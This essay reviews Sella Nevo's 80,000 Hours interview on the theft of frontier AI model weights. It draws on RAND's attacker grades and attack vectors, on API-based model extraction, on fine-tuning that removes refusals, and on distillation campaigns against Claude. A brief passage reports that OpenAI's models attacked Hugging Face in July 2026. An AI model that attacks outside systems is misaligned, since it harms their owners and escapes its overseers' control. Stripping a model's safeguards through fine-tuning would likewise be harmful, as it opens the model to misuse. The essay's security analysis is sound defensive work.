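# Sella Nevo on the theft of frontier AI model weights (80,000 Hours Podcast #195, 2024)

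## The interview and what stolen weights would give a thief

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is episode 195 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, released by the careers charity 80,000 Hours on 1 August 2024. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, talks to Sella Nevo for about two hours about the theft of frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. At the time, Nevo directed the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies at RAND, an American research organisation. He was also the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published in May 2024, and most of what he told Rodriguez comes from it. He and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for that report. The last minutes of the episode cover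 careers in information security and Nevo's earlier work on flood forecasting, which has reduced injuries and costs from floods across Africa and Asia.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network over huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts these numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the model's weights. They hold its abilities, and together with the architecture (the structure of the calculation) they are enough to run it. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

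Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Most frontier developers let outsiders do this only through an API, an interface that takes questions and returns answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a modest amount of text, and it can add or remove behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests.

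### What a thief saves and what a thief escapes

Nevo argued that stealing a model's weights spares the thief the expense of developing them, which includes computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements. He said training OpenAI's GPT-4 took $78 million and thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip on which these models run), and training Google's Gemini Ultra took nearly $200 million. He put the thief's saving at "at least hundreds of millions of dollars". That is more than his figure for GPT-4, but he thought the real saving was even larger, because training costs leave out talent and infrastructure.

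Training costs have grown since, though for 2026 the growth in compute is better documented than the growth in spending. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report with Nevo among its authors, puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives about the same rate for 2020 to 2024 and thinks it has since slowed. Spending rises more slowly than compute because chips get cheaper per operation, but the successors of a $200 million model probably still cost several times as much. The much lower figure reported for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, $5.6 million, covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, which a thief would also avoid paying for, and analysts cited in *Securing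 AI Algorithmic Insights* estimate the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Using the weights is cheap by comparison. Nevo put the cost at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes (three words make about four tokens). RAND converted this to roughly $0.0065 "per word", which must be a mistake for per thousand words. The thief also needs some competence in machine learning and the model's architecture, which may be recoverable from the structure of the weights. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes".

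The developer also loses control of a stolen model. A company can monitor its API traffic for signs of misuse, but it can't see how a copy is used on someone else's machines. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. Later research supports Nevo's point. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. Each step is one small update of the weights, so this takes very little work.

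### Strategic advantage and catastrophic misuse

Nevo separates two harms. The first is strategic, in which a rival state copies a leading model and gains economically or in national power more broadly. The second is misuse, in which a terrorist organisation, a rogue state or a hacker group with violent aims uses the model to do something terrible. Misuse worries him more because a strategic lead shrinks as everyone else improves, while a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

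Biology is his main example, because he thinks no other technology today would let anyone kill as many people. He warned Rodriguez that he might be biased, since much of his other work is on biosecurity, and in 2024 he thought it unclear whether language models would make a major difference there. Developers have since moved towards his view. In statements from 2025 collected by O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological weapons, and OpenAI said it had decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

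To show that some people would try, Nevo brought up ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built on GPT-4 within a month of that model's launch and instructed to destroy humanity. The agent failed, and the example is weak evidence about theft in particular because its maker didn't have or need stolen weights.

### The Llama and Miqu leaks

Two capable models had already leaked by the time of the interview. Meta's original Llama, at or near the frontier in 2023, appeared online after the company gave it to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it. He believed that one person with access had published it. Meta had planned to release the model openly anyway. In early 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's clients anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model close to Mistral's mid-range product, to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed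 an "overenthusiastic employee" and jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider giving the company credit.

Nevo thought neither leak was a real test of security, because neither company had tried hard to contain its model and nobody had to break through any defenses. The one lesson he drew from Llama was that guardrails added by fine-tuning do not hold once outsiders have the weights. RAND had treated the leaks as more significant, counting "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak among the most capable models of their time. Nevo's reading is fairer. The two cases show that leaked weights cannot be recalled, but they are little evidence of how well a closely guarded model would withstand an attack.

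### How far the argument holds

Rodriguez pointed out that a stolen model is soon out of date. Nevo agreed that this matters for competition between states, though he said theft might still bring "years of advantage". He denied that it matters for misuse, and he seems right. An advantage of years is doubtful now, because a state that steals nothing can download an open-weight model instead of starting from nothing.

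Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much it would lose by doing so. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days back to the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind. The research institute Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Public tests may somewhat overstate how well open models perform. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private data.

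On these figures, stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief only months, which seriously weakens the strategic half of Nevo's case. It weakens the case less if the thief takes a model that is not on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an intruder inside a developer's network could take the newest weights there. Outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are. Open-weight developers may also hold back dangerous abilities, in which case the lag in general ability understates what theft would add.

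Moonshot tried to keep knowledge of cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about them from its training, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. This approach challenges Nevo, who told Rodriguez that trained-in guardrails "don't really matter". He was talking about refusals, which leave the underlying knowledge in the weights. If the weights never contained that knowledge, a thief would have to add it.

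O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this for biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about risky biology filtered out. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. The filtered models scored low and showed no measurable loss of general ability. The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered ones showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted.

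The same researchers point out that this might mean little to a determined attacker. Someone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect that the bottleneck is good training text. The test and dataset they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material is harmless. A filtered model could also use the relevant facts when someone supplied them in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models tested were also small and far from the frontier.

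Moonshot's own results are less encouraging. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as the old one. However, this is not a clean test of filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes in later training, so the cuts probably never touched the text from which the base model learned. Attacking software also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Facts about pathogens are easier to isolate because they come from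 a small share of the documents. Filtering therefore has the best chance of preventing the harm that Nevo fears most, provided that the developer has done it and the thief has no expert to supply the missing knowledge.

The cost of running a model, the cheap half of Nevo's comparison, has changed too. Since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers have got better results by letting a model produce long chains of reasoning before it answers, and each token of reasoning uses compute. Ord considers a future in which training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-5 while the compute behind each answer grows a hundredfold. Theft would then save little for anyone who wanted to run the model at scale, because they would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the larger cost of running it. The February 2025 version of Ord's essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought,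 2025), says this shift would "lower" the importance of securing weights, which by October he had qualified to "somewhat lower".

Prices in 2026 partly support Nevo. His figure of half a cent per 1,000 tokens is $5 per million. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the price is still of the order he gave. But the number of tokens has grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million in the firm's main set of tests, at an average cost of $2.11 per task. A government that ran a hundred million such tasks a day would spend more than Gemini Ultra's training bill every day, and would need enough data centres to run them. For a group that wanted help with one weapon, the cost would be negligible. Ord notes this exception and adds that if extra thinking time lifts weaker models to the level that a few dangerous tasks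 require, more models become worth stealing for that purpose.

His scenario also depends on how developers use the extra compute. They can use it for training instead, for example by having one model work through many problems and training the next on the results. The spending then goes into producing the weights again, and Nevo's original comparison applies again.

### Why weights before code and algorithms

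Rodriguez said she would have guessed that a company's code, or its most powerful algorithms, needed protection more than the weights did. Nevo agreed that those need protection too, but described the weights as the place to start. RAND gave two reasons for this. The first is the argument from cost and misuse. The second is that weights are easier to defend. They are large, which makes copying them easier to notice, and although many people use them, few need to read them in full. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often come from public sources.

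In a report of 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues returned to the part left aside earlier, algorithmic insights. These are new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the secrets are worth a great deal. The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways an adversary could get at them. It adds six to the 38 in the 2024 report on weights, including drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning it from people who have left the company. Unlike terabytes of weights, an insight can be passed on in speech. Experts at the team's workshop remarked that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language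 models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Weights and algorithmic insights also suit different thieves. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. An insight gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", which a thief can apply to successive generations of models, but only with the chips, data and engineers to train them. For a large state, some insights may be worth more than any single model. A terrorist group could do little with a recipe for training a model except sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do identify some cheaper techniques, such as fine-tuning and prompting methods, that would help a small team get more out of a model that is already public. With that exception, Nevo's choice to work on protecting weights first fits his concerns, because the people he worries about most could use stolen weights but not most stolen algorithms.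 Guarding the weights is also a first step towards guarding the algorithms, because the 2026 measures add to those for weights, and a thief who has the weights can sometimes work out part of how the developer made them.

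## Who might steal the weights, and how they could get in

The terrorist groups and rogue states that worry Nevo most differ greatly in what they can do. RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The budgets below are the same in the interview and in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo's headcounts are less precise and slightly higher than RAND's, and the times for OC3 to OC5 come from RAND.

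| Grade | RAND's name for it | People (Nevo) | People (RAND) | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | one | one | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | one | one | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | dozens | ten | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | hundreds | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
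| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | perhaps thousands | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

OC1 covers hobbyists who try ready-made scripts on many targets. A 15-year-old broke into the US Department of Defense in 1999, but Nevo thought a teenager working alone would be unlikely to manage that now. He placed groups such as Anonymous and the large Russian ransomware gangs at OC3, and RAND adds well-resourced terrorist organisations. A terrorist group that wanted a model's help with a biological weapon would therefore probably attack at OC3, well below the level of a major state. Most countries can do no better than OC4. The most capable countries run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

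The budgets understate what states can do, because they cover one operation and leave out the tools, infrastructure and trained staff that a leading state has already paid for. RAND therefore considers the full cost of developing an attack a poor guide to what a state spends to use it.

A researcher who decides to steal the model has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, yet RAND puts both in OC3. Nevo explained that both can get past the first line of defence, because the employee is already behind it and the syndicate can use flaws that nobody else knows about. To stop either, a company then needs many of the same further layers, at roughly the same cost. Grouping them makes sense for planning defences, but it hides the differences between the attackers. For each attack, RAND scored OC3 by whichever member of the group was best at it, so the scores describe a composite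 attacker with a syndicate's tools and an employee's access.

### How RAND scored 38 ways in

RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing real login details, undermining access controls, bypassing them, using attacks specific to AI systems, reaching data or networks that should be inaccessible, entering buildings, attacking through suppliers, and manipulating people. The AI category includes extraction and distillation, which exploit a model's answers. Most of the vectors would be familiar to any security professional, though the list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.

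The team collected candidate attack vectors from the literature and from its 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies and six in national security. It then looked for a real case of each attack. A vector with no public case could stay on the list if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several testified that it had happened in secret.

The experts also judged how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a score of 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with ordinary protections. Success means getting meaningfully closer to the weights, though several obstacles may remain.

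A frontier developer is probably better defended than that, and a real theft usually needs several successes in a row, so the scores overstate the chance that a single operation obtains the weights. But attackers can try again. If five independent operations each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The scores are also rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

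RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its own scores give nine:

- deliberate backdoors in security products
- model extraction
- side channels
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into secure hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- planting a job candidate
- putting pressure on the organisation as a whole

Some of these attack vectors are hard even for the strongest attackers (OC5), for whom backdoors and military takeover score only 2. Criminals or insiders can use the other 29 vectors at least some of the time.

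### Software flaws and suppliers

When asked which attack worried him most, Nevo started with the most common kind, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run code on an employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, and copies the weights. Vendors fix the flaws they know about, so the most useful flaw is a zero-day, which the attacker knows about but the vendor has not yet found or fixed. RAND cites market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so the cheapest zero-days are just within an OC2 attacker's budget and the most expensive are beyond an OC3 attacker's. It scores finding and using a single zero-day at 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3.

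An attacker can also go through a supplier, as in Nevo's main example, the SolarWinds hack. SolarWinds sells software for managing company networks. Nevo identified the attackers as Cozy Bear, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. They got into the company, probably through a reseller of Microsoft products, and altered the system that assembles SolarWinds' software, so that its developers saw their own legitimate code while customers received an update with a hidden backdoor. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations downloaded it. The attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the US Treasury and the Pentagon, and carried out each of those intrusions by hand. They had about 14 months of undetected access.

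The official American count matches Nevo's first number but is lower on the second. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response and whom RAND later thanked as one of its experts, said that roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the update and that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nevo's total also includes foreign victims such as NATO and the European Parliament, which may explain some of the difference. Both counts include organisations that had serious security of their own but were compromised through a product they had bought.

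Nevo thought AI companies were especially vulnerable because machine learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure". Developers rush to release products, the built-in software of GPUs usually goes unaudited, and training software depends on a lot of other people's code. RAND cites flaws in Ray, a framework used by many leading AI companies, that let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

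States have further advantages. Nevo said that China requires any researcher or organisation with a footprint there to report newly found flaws to the government, which hands them to its own hackers. He guessed that China held dozens or hundreds of zero-days. Strong attackers can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors. RAND notes that the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. In an earlier RAND study, the median time before an outsider also found a hidden flaw was five years.

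Three layers of protection may well stop an attacker with one or two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 may have one for every layer. RAND scores access to zero-days in such numbers at 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, though this was one of the points its experts disagreed on most.

Nevo was even more concerned that intelligence agencies sometimes know whole classes of attack years before anyone else. His example was differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by studying how differences in the input affect the output. It was publicly discovered in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by the mid-1970s and then learned that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it. Nevo inferred that until about 1989 the agency could "pretty much undermine almost any encryption". RAND's account is less alarming, because the NSA secretly used what it knew to strengthen the Data Encryption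 Standard, the American government's standard cipher. But RAND also reports an allegation that the agency kept that cipher's key short enough to break by trying every possibility. The example is better evidence that the NSA had a long head start than that it could break almost any encryption.

### Insiders and people taken in

Ana Montes had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice in the 1980s and spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her, and she agreed to help. From 1985 to 2001 she passed it secrets from inside the American intelligence community, including the identities of undercover officers in Cuba. That community failed to catch her for 16 years, and an AI company with lighter vetting should not expect to do better.

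Montes knew whom she was helping, but Nevo thought recruiters would often hide this and build a story around what an employee already believes. An employee who wants AI to belong to everyone might hear from a group that claims the same goal, while one who finds the company too secretive might be approached by someone posing as a journalist. The requests start small, and the recruiter can use each favour to blackmail the employee. Some states use threats from the start, and Nevo mentioned accusations that Russia had forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening their families. A state willing to wait can also get its own agent hired. Nevo's example was Kim Philby, whom the Soviet Union recruited soon after he left Cambridge and directed towards the most sensitive parts of the British government.

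RAND scores both bribery and extortion at 4 for OC3 and OC4, and at 5 for OC5. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, although only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats. Experts at the 2025 workshop behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report on algorithmic insights ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. That ranking applies only partly to weights, which can't leak in conversation as algorithmic insights can.

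Attackers can sometimes get in without a willing insider. Hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about 29 October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance's own account describes a sham job interview, a tampered developer tool and the misuse of an internal AI tool (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

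Nevo had associated financial motives mainly with the lower grades of attacker, but this theft was a state operation for money. Radcliffe writes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities had already linked the group to thefts meant to raise revenue for the regime. A government with no use for a frontier model might therefore steal one to sell. It would need to find a buyer, though, whereas stolen cryptocurrency only has to be laundered. An attacker's grade indicates what it could do if simpler methods failed, and the sham interview was one of those simpler methods. RAND scores social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, at 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards.

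RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The Binance theft brought in about eight times the higher figure and more than six times the budget of an OC5 operation. That much money removes the budget limit, but an OC5 operation also requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge, which money alone does not buy.

### Side channels and isolated networks

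A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's physical effects, such as its power use, timing or sound. Nevo's example was RSA, a widely used encryption method that involves raising a number to a secret power. A common way to compute this goes through the binary digits of the secret, squaring at every digit and also multiplying when the digit is 1. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so a record of power use over time can reveal the secret. If the secret were 13, which is 1101 in binary, the record after the first digit would show a squaring and a multiplication, then a squaring alone, then a squaring and a multiplication.

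Nevo called this an old example. In a newer one, researchers showed that malware on a phone lying on a desk could work out a password from the sound of someone typing it on a computer. Here too, several governments knew of such attacks around the Second World War, decades before the first unclassified paper appeared in 1985.

Side channels are slow, however, and weights are enormous. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, about four billion times the length of a common 2,048-bit RSA key. Many experts therefore consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, and RAND treats side channels mainly as a way to steal a key that unlocks the weights. It scores them at 1 up to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

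An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but people still have to bring in updates and training data and take out finished models. They usually use USB sticks, which can carry malware in both directions. Stuxnet, the best-known case, reached Iran's nuclear facilities and destroyed centrifuges. It used at least four zero-days and could spread by USB stick, among other ways. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware frameworks from a 15-year period that were built to cross air gaps by USB, all with suspected links to states.

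Stealing weights is harder than what Stuxnet did in one respect, because after getting a program in, the thief must also get terabytes out through occasional contacts that someone may be watching. RAND's scores of 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 4 for OC5 reflect the difficulty. But a company that sells access to a model has to run a copy on connected servers, so a thief may not need to cross the air gap.

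### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

RAND's experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. Nevo said this was because the industry sees tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks a year and very few advanced ones. Some experts told his team that standard industry practice protects a company against even the most capable states, while others said nothing physically possible would stop those states.

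Nevo thought the evidence clearly ruled out the first view. States and other attackers have broken into organisations that had invested heavily in security, and RAND's examples include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. He thought the second view only "slightly overstates it", because there are secrets that countries wanted and never got. He named none, so this argument is less convincing than his argument against the first view. He thought better security makes an attack more expensive, so fewer attackers can afford it. That can be true even if the second view is right about OC5.

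RAND adds that publicly known attacks make advanced methods look rarer and less feasible than they are. Most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND is probably right, but outsiders can't check how many attacks stay hidden. Secrecy also hides failures, so if states often try and fail unnoticed, the known cases make them look more successful than they are.

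In August 2024, Nevo could name only two leaks of capable models, Llama and Miqu, and neither involved a break-in. Because there was little direct evidence about weights, he based his argument that a determined thief could steal closely guarded ones on what attackers had done to other kinds of target.

### Zero-days when AI does the work

In 2024 RAND marked seven attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five in the AI category. It didn't include finding zero-days, which now looks like an oversight. Zero-days were scarce because finding them took skilled people, and large organisations had an edge because they could employ dozens of them. Models can now do some of this work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, solved most of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's own test, though the test measured how well the model could use flaws, not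 whether it could find them.

The gap between OC2 and OC3 on single zero-days, where they score 2 and 4, has therefore probably narrowed. States' advantage in the number of zero-days they hold should last longer. A small group with a model still lacks years of stockpiled flaws and a law that forces researchers to hand over their discoveries, and a state can afford to run far more copies of the same model. Defenders can also use these models to find and fix flaws in their own code first, but this helps only where someone audits the code. By Nevo's account, often no one audited the software and chips behind AI.

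The grades may need revising because they depend partly on how many people work on an operation. A lone attacker with $10,000 and a capable model is still OC2 by headcount and budget, but may do work that took a team in 2024. The grades are also based on the assumption that a person decides to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

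## Copying a model through its answers

Some thieves can copy a model without entering the developer's network. They send it questions through its API, as any customer can, and work from the answers. In model extraction, they try to infer the model's actual weights, exactly or nearly. In distillation, they train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model has its own weights, which may look nothing like the original's, and it resembles the original mainly on the kinds of questions used to train it.

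People often confuse distillation with model extraction. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) gives "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation attacks, and Nevo complained that some people call extraction "model inversion", a term others use for a different attack. The difference between distillation and extraction matters to a thief with a violent purpose. Someone who extracted the weights could fine-tune away the refusals, just as if they had stolen the file, while a distiller can learn only from what the model doesn't refuse to answer.

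### One layer for under $20

Nevo's best evidence for extraction was *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). With OpenAI's permission, the researchers, some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, used the public API to recover the last layer of OpenAI models.

A language model finishes each step by turning a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If g(p) is that list for a prompt p, then

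scores = W · g(p)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. A final function turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192. Each prompt therefore produces 32,000 scores, but only h numbers lie behind them. Once an attacker has the scores for more than h prompts, every new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets is h, the model's width. The same scores also give W, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. Nobody can remove this ambiguity completely, because different versions of the weights give identical answers.

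Recovering the layer cost $4 for Ada and $12 for Babbage, two small OpenAI models that the company has since retired. The researchers recovered only the width for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

The last layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights, about 262 million, or 0.4%, in the 65-billion-parameter Llama, one of the open models used to test the method. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the rest of the network is non-linear, and they did not expect to steal a whole production model bit for bit. Earlier attacks had recovered complete networks, but only small and simple ones. Those attacks rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impractical when the input is made of words.

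OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A second group of researchers had found the same weakness independently, so a thief could have found it too.

Nobody seems to have published a way to get past that single layer in 2025 or 2026. This would not reassure Nevo much. He told Rodriguez that academics publish their attacks while people who mean to use them keep quiet, and that the incentive to keep quiet grows as models become more valuable. He is right about the incentive, but there would also be nothing published if no such attack existed.

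### Hash functions and SIM cards

Nevo argues by analogy with cryptography that someone may yet extract a whole model. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, say 256 bits, from which nobody should be able to recover the input. Second-generation mobile phones used one to prove their identity. The network sent the SIM card a random number, the card hashed the number together with a secret key it held, and the network checked the result.

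Researchers then found that they could send chosen numbers to a card and work out its key from the results. By Nevo's account, this took 50,000 to 70,000 queries at first, so manufacturers made cards that disabled themselves after too many. A few years later, eight queries were enough. IBM researchers published an eight-query attack in 2002, which also used side-channel measurements of the card. If Nevo meant that attack, the drop to eight was partly due to physical access, which an API customer doesn't have.

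In the analogy, the prompt is the random number, the weights are the key and the answer is the result. Cryptographers spend years designing hash functions to protect the key. Nobody designed neural networks to protect their weights, so Nevo guessed that they protect them less well. Rodriguez pointed out, and Nevo accepted, that the analogy doesn't hold for size. The SIM card's key was 128 bits long, so a handful of results could contain enough information to determine it, whereas a frontier model's weights take up trillions of bits.

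Some of RAND's experts called extraction trivial, while others called it mathematically impossible. Nevo didn't know whether a new attack would take a cryptographer a few months or top researchers several years. He pointed out that repeating an attack can be much easier than discovering it. Once the SIM weakness was public, people could buy a device that copied a card in 30 seconds. RAND scored extraction as out of reach for attackers below OC4, but a published method could change that immediately.

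### The information argument

Nevo thought the strongest argument against extraction was about how much information the answers contain. A record of n bits of answers can take at most 2ⁿ forms, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ models. If the weights really contain 10 trillion bits of information, no method can recover them from a billion bits of answers.

Nevo replied that the thief may need fewer bits and can collect more. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the data to steal to a quarter. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network handle any given piece of text. Nevo described such a model as eight independent models, of which a thief might want just one. He also said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users. If each receives at least 1,000 bits, ChatGPT sends out at least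 100 billion bits a day. A thief posing as millions of users might receive a tenth of that.

| What the thief wants | Bits needed | Days at 10 billion bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 10 trillion | 1,000 |
| The model at 4 bits per weight | 2.5 trillion | 250 |
| One expert of eight, at 4 bits per weight | about 310 billion | about 31 |

The last row is doubtful. Experts in a typical mixture share the rest of the network, and the model chooses among them again for each token in each layer, so one expert would not work alone. Nevo's user count was also probably a weekly figure. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in late August 2024. If 100 million people each came once a week, the 31 days would become about seven months. The time would be shorter if people asked more than one question, as many do, or got longer answers than the short ones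 he assumed.

A bigger problem is that the table counts every bit of output as new information about the weights. Anyone with another good language model could predict most of an ordinary answer, so the answer reveals little about this model's weights. The real requirement could therefore be many times higher. An attacker inside the company's network might still meet it because, as Nevo noted, they could query the model faster and with less monitoring.

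Even then, the thief would need a way to turn the answers into weights, and Nevo was clear that he wasn't offering one. He used his arithmetic only to refute one supposed proof that extraction is impossible.

### Distillation

Distillation doesn't need such a breakthrough. A developer fine-tunes another model on a strong model's answers, or has the strong model grade the other model's attempts and trains it on the grades. Companies routinely do this with their own products. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April.

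In 2024 Nevo said that many open models had learned from closed ones, in some cases through ordinary APIs. Even where this distillation saves little compute, it spares developers much of the work of gathering data and discovering training methods. Many people were unconcerned because the copies are usually worse than the originals. Nevo thought that view was broadly reasonable but considered it plausible that distillation would become "a major concern", which it had become by 2026.

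According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

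The reported numbers then grew. In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). In September it accused seven Chinese labs of distillation and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At Nevo's 1,000 bits per answer, that operation would have collected about 150 billion bits, half of his smallest target. Since answers to coding and reasoning tasks are usually far longer, a distiller may already have gathered as much output as he imagined for extraction.

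Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide these or show only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

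A set of traces doesn't have to be huge to be useful. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used about 283,000 correct traces from each of two models, and compressed them to between 12% and 30% of the original number of training tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about half as many as one of these research sets, though far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million.

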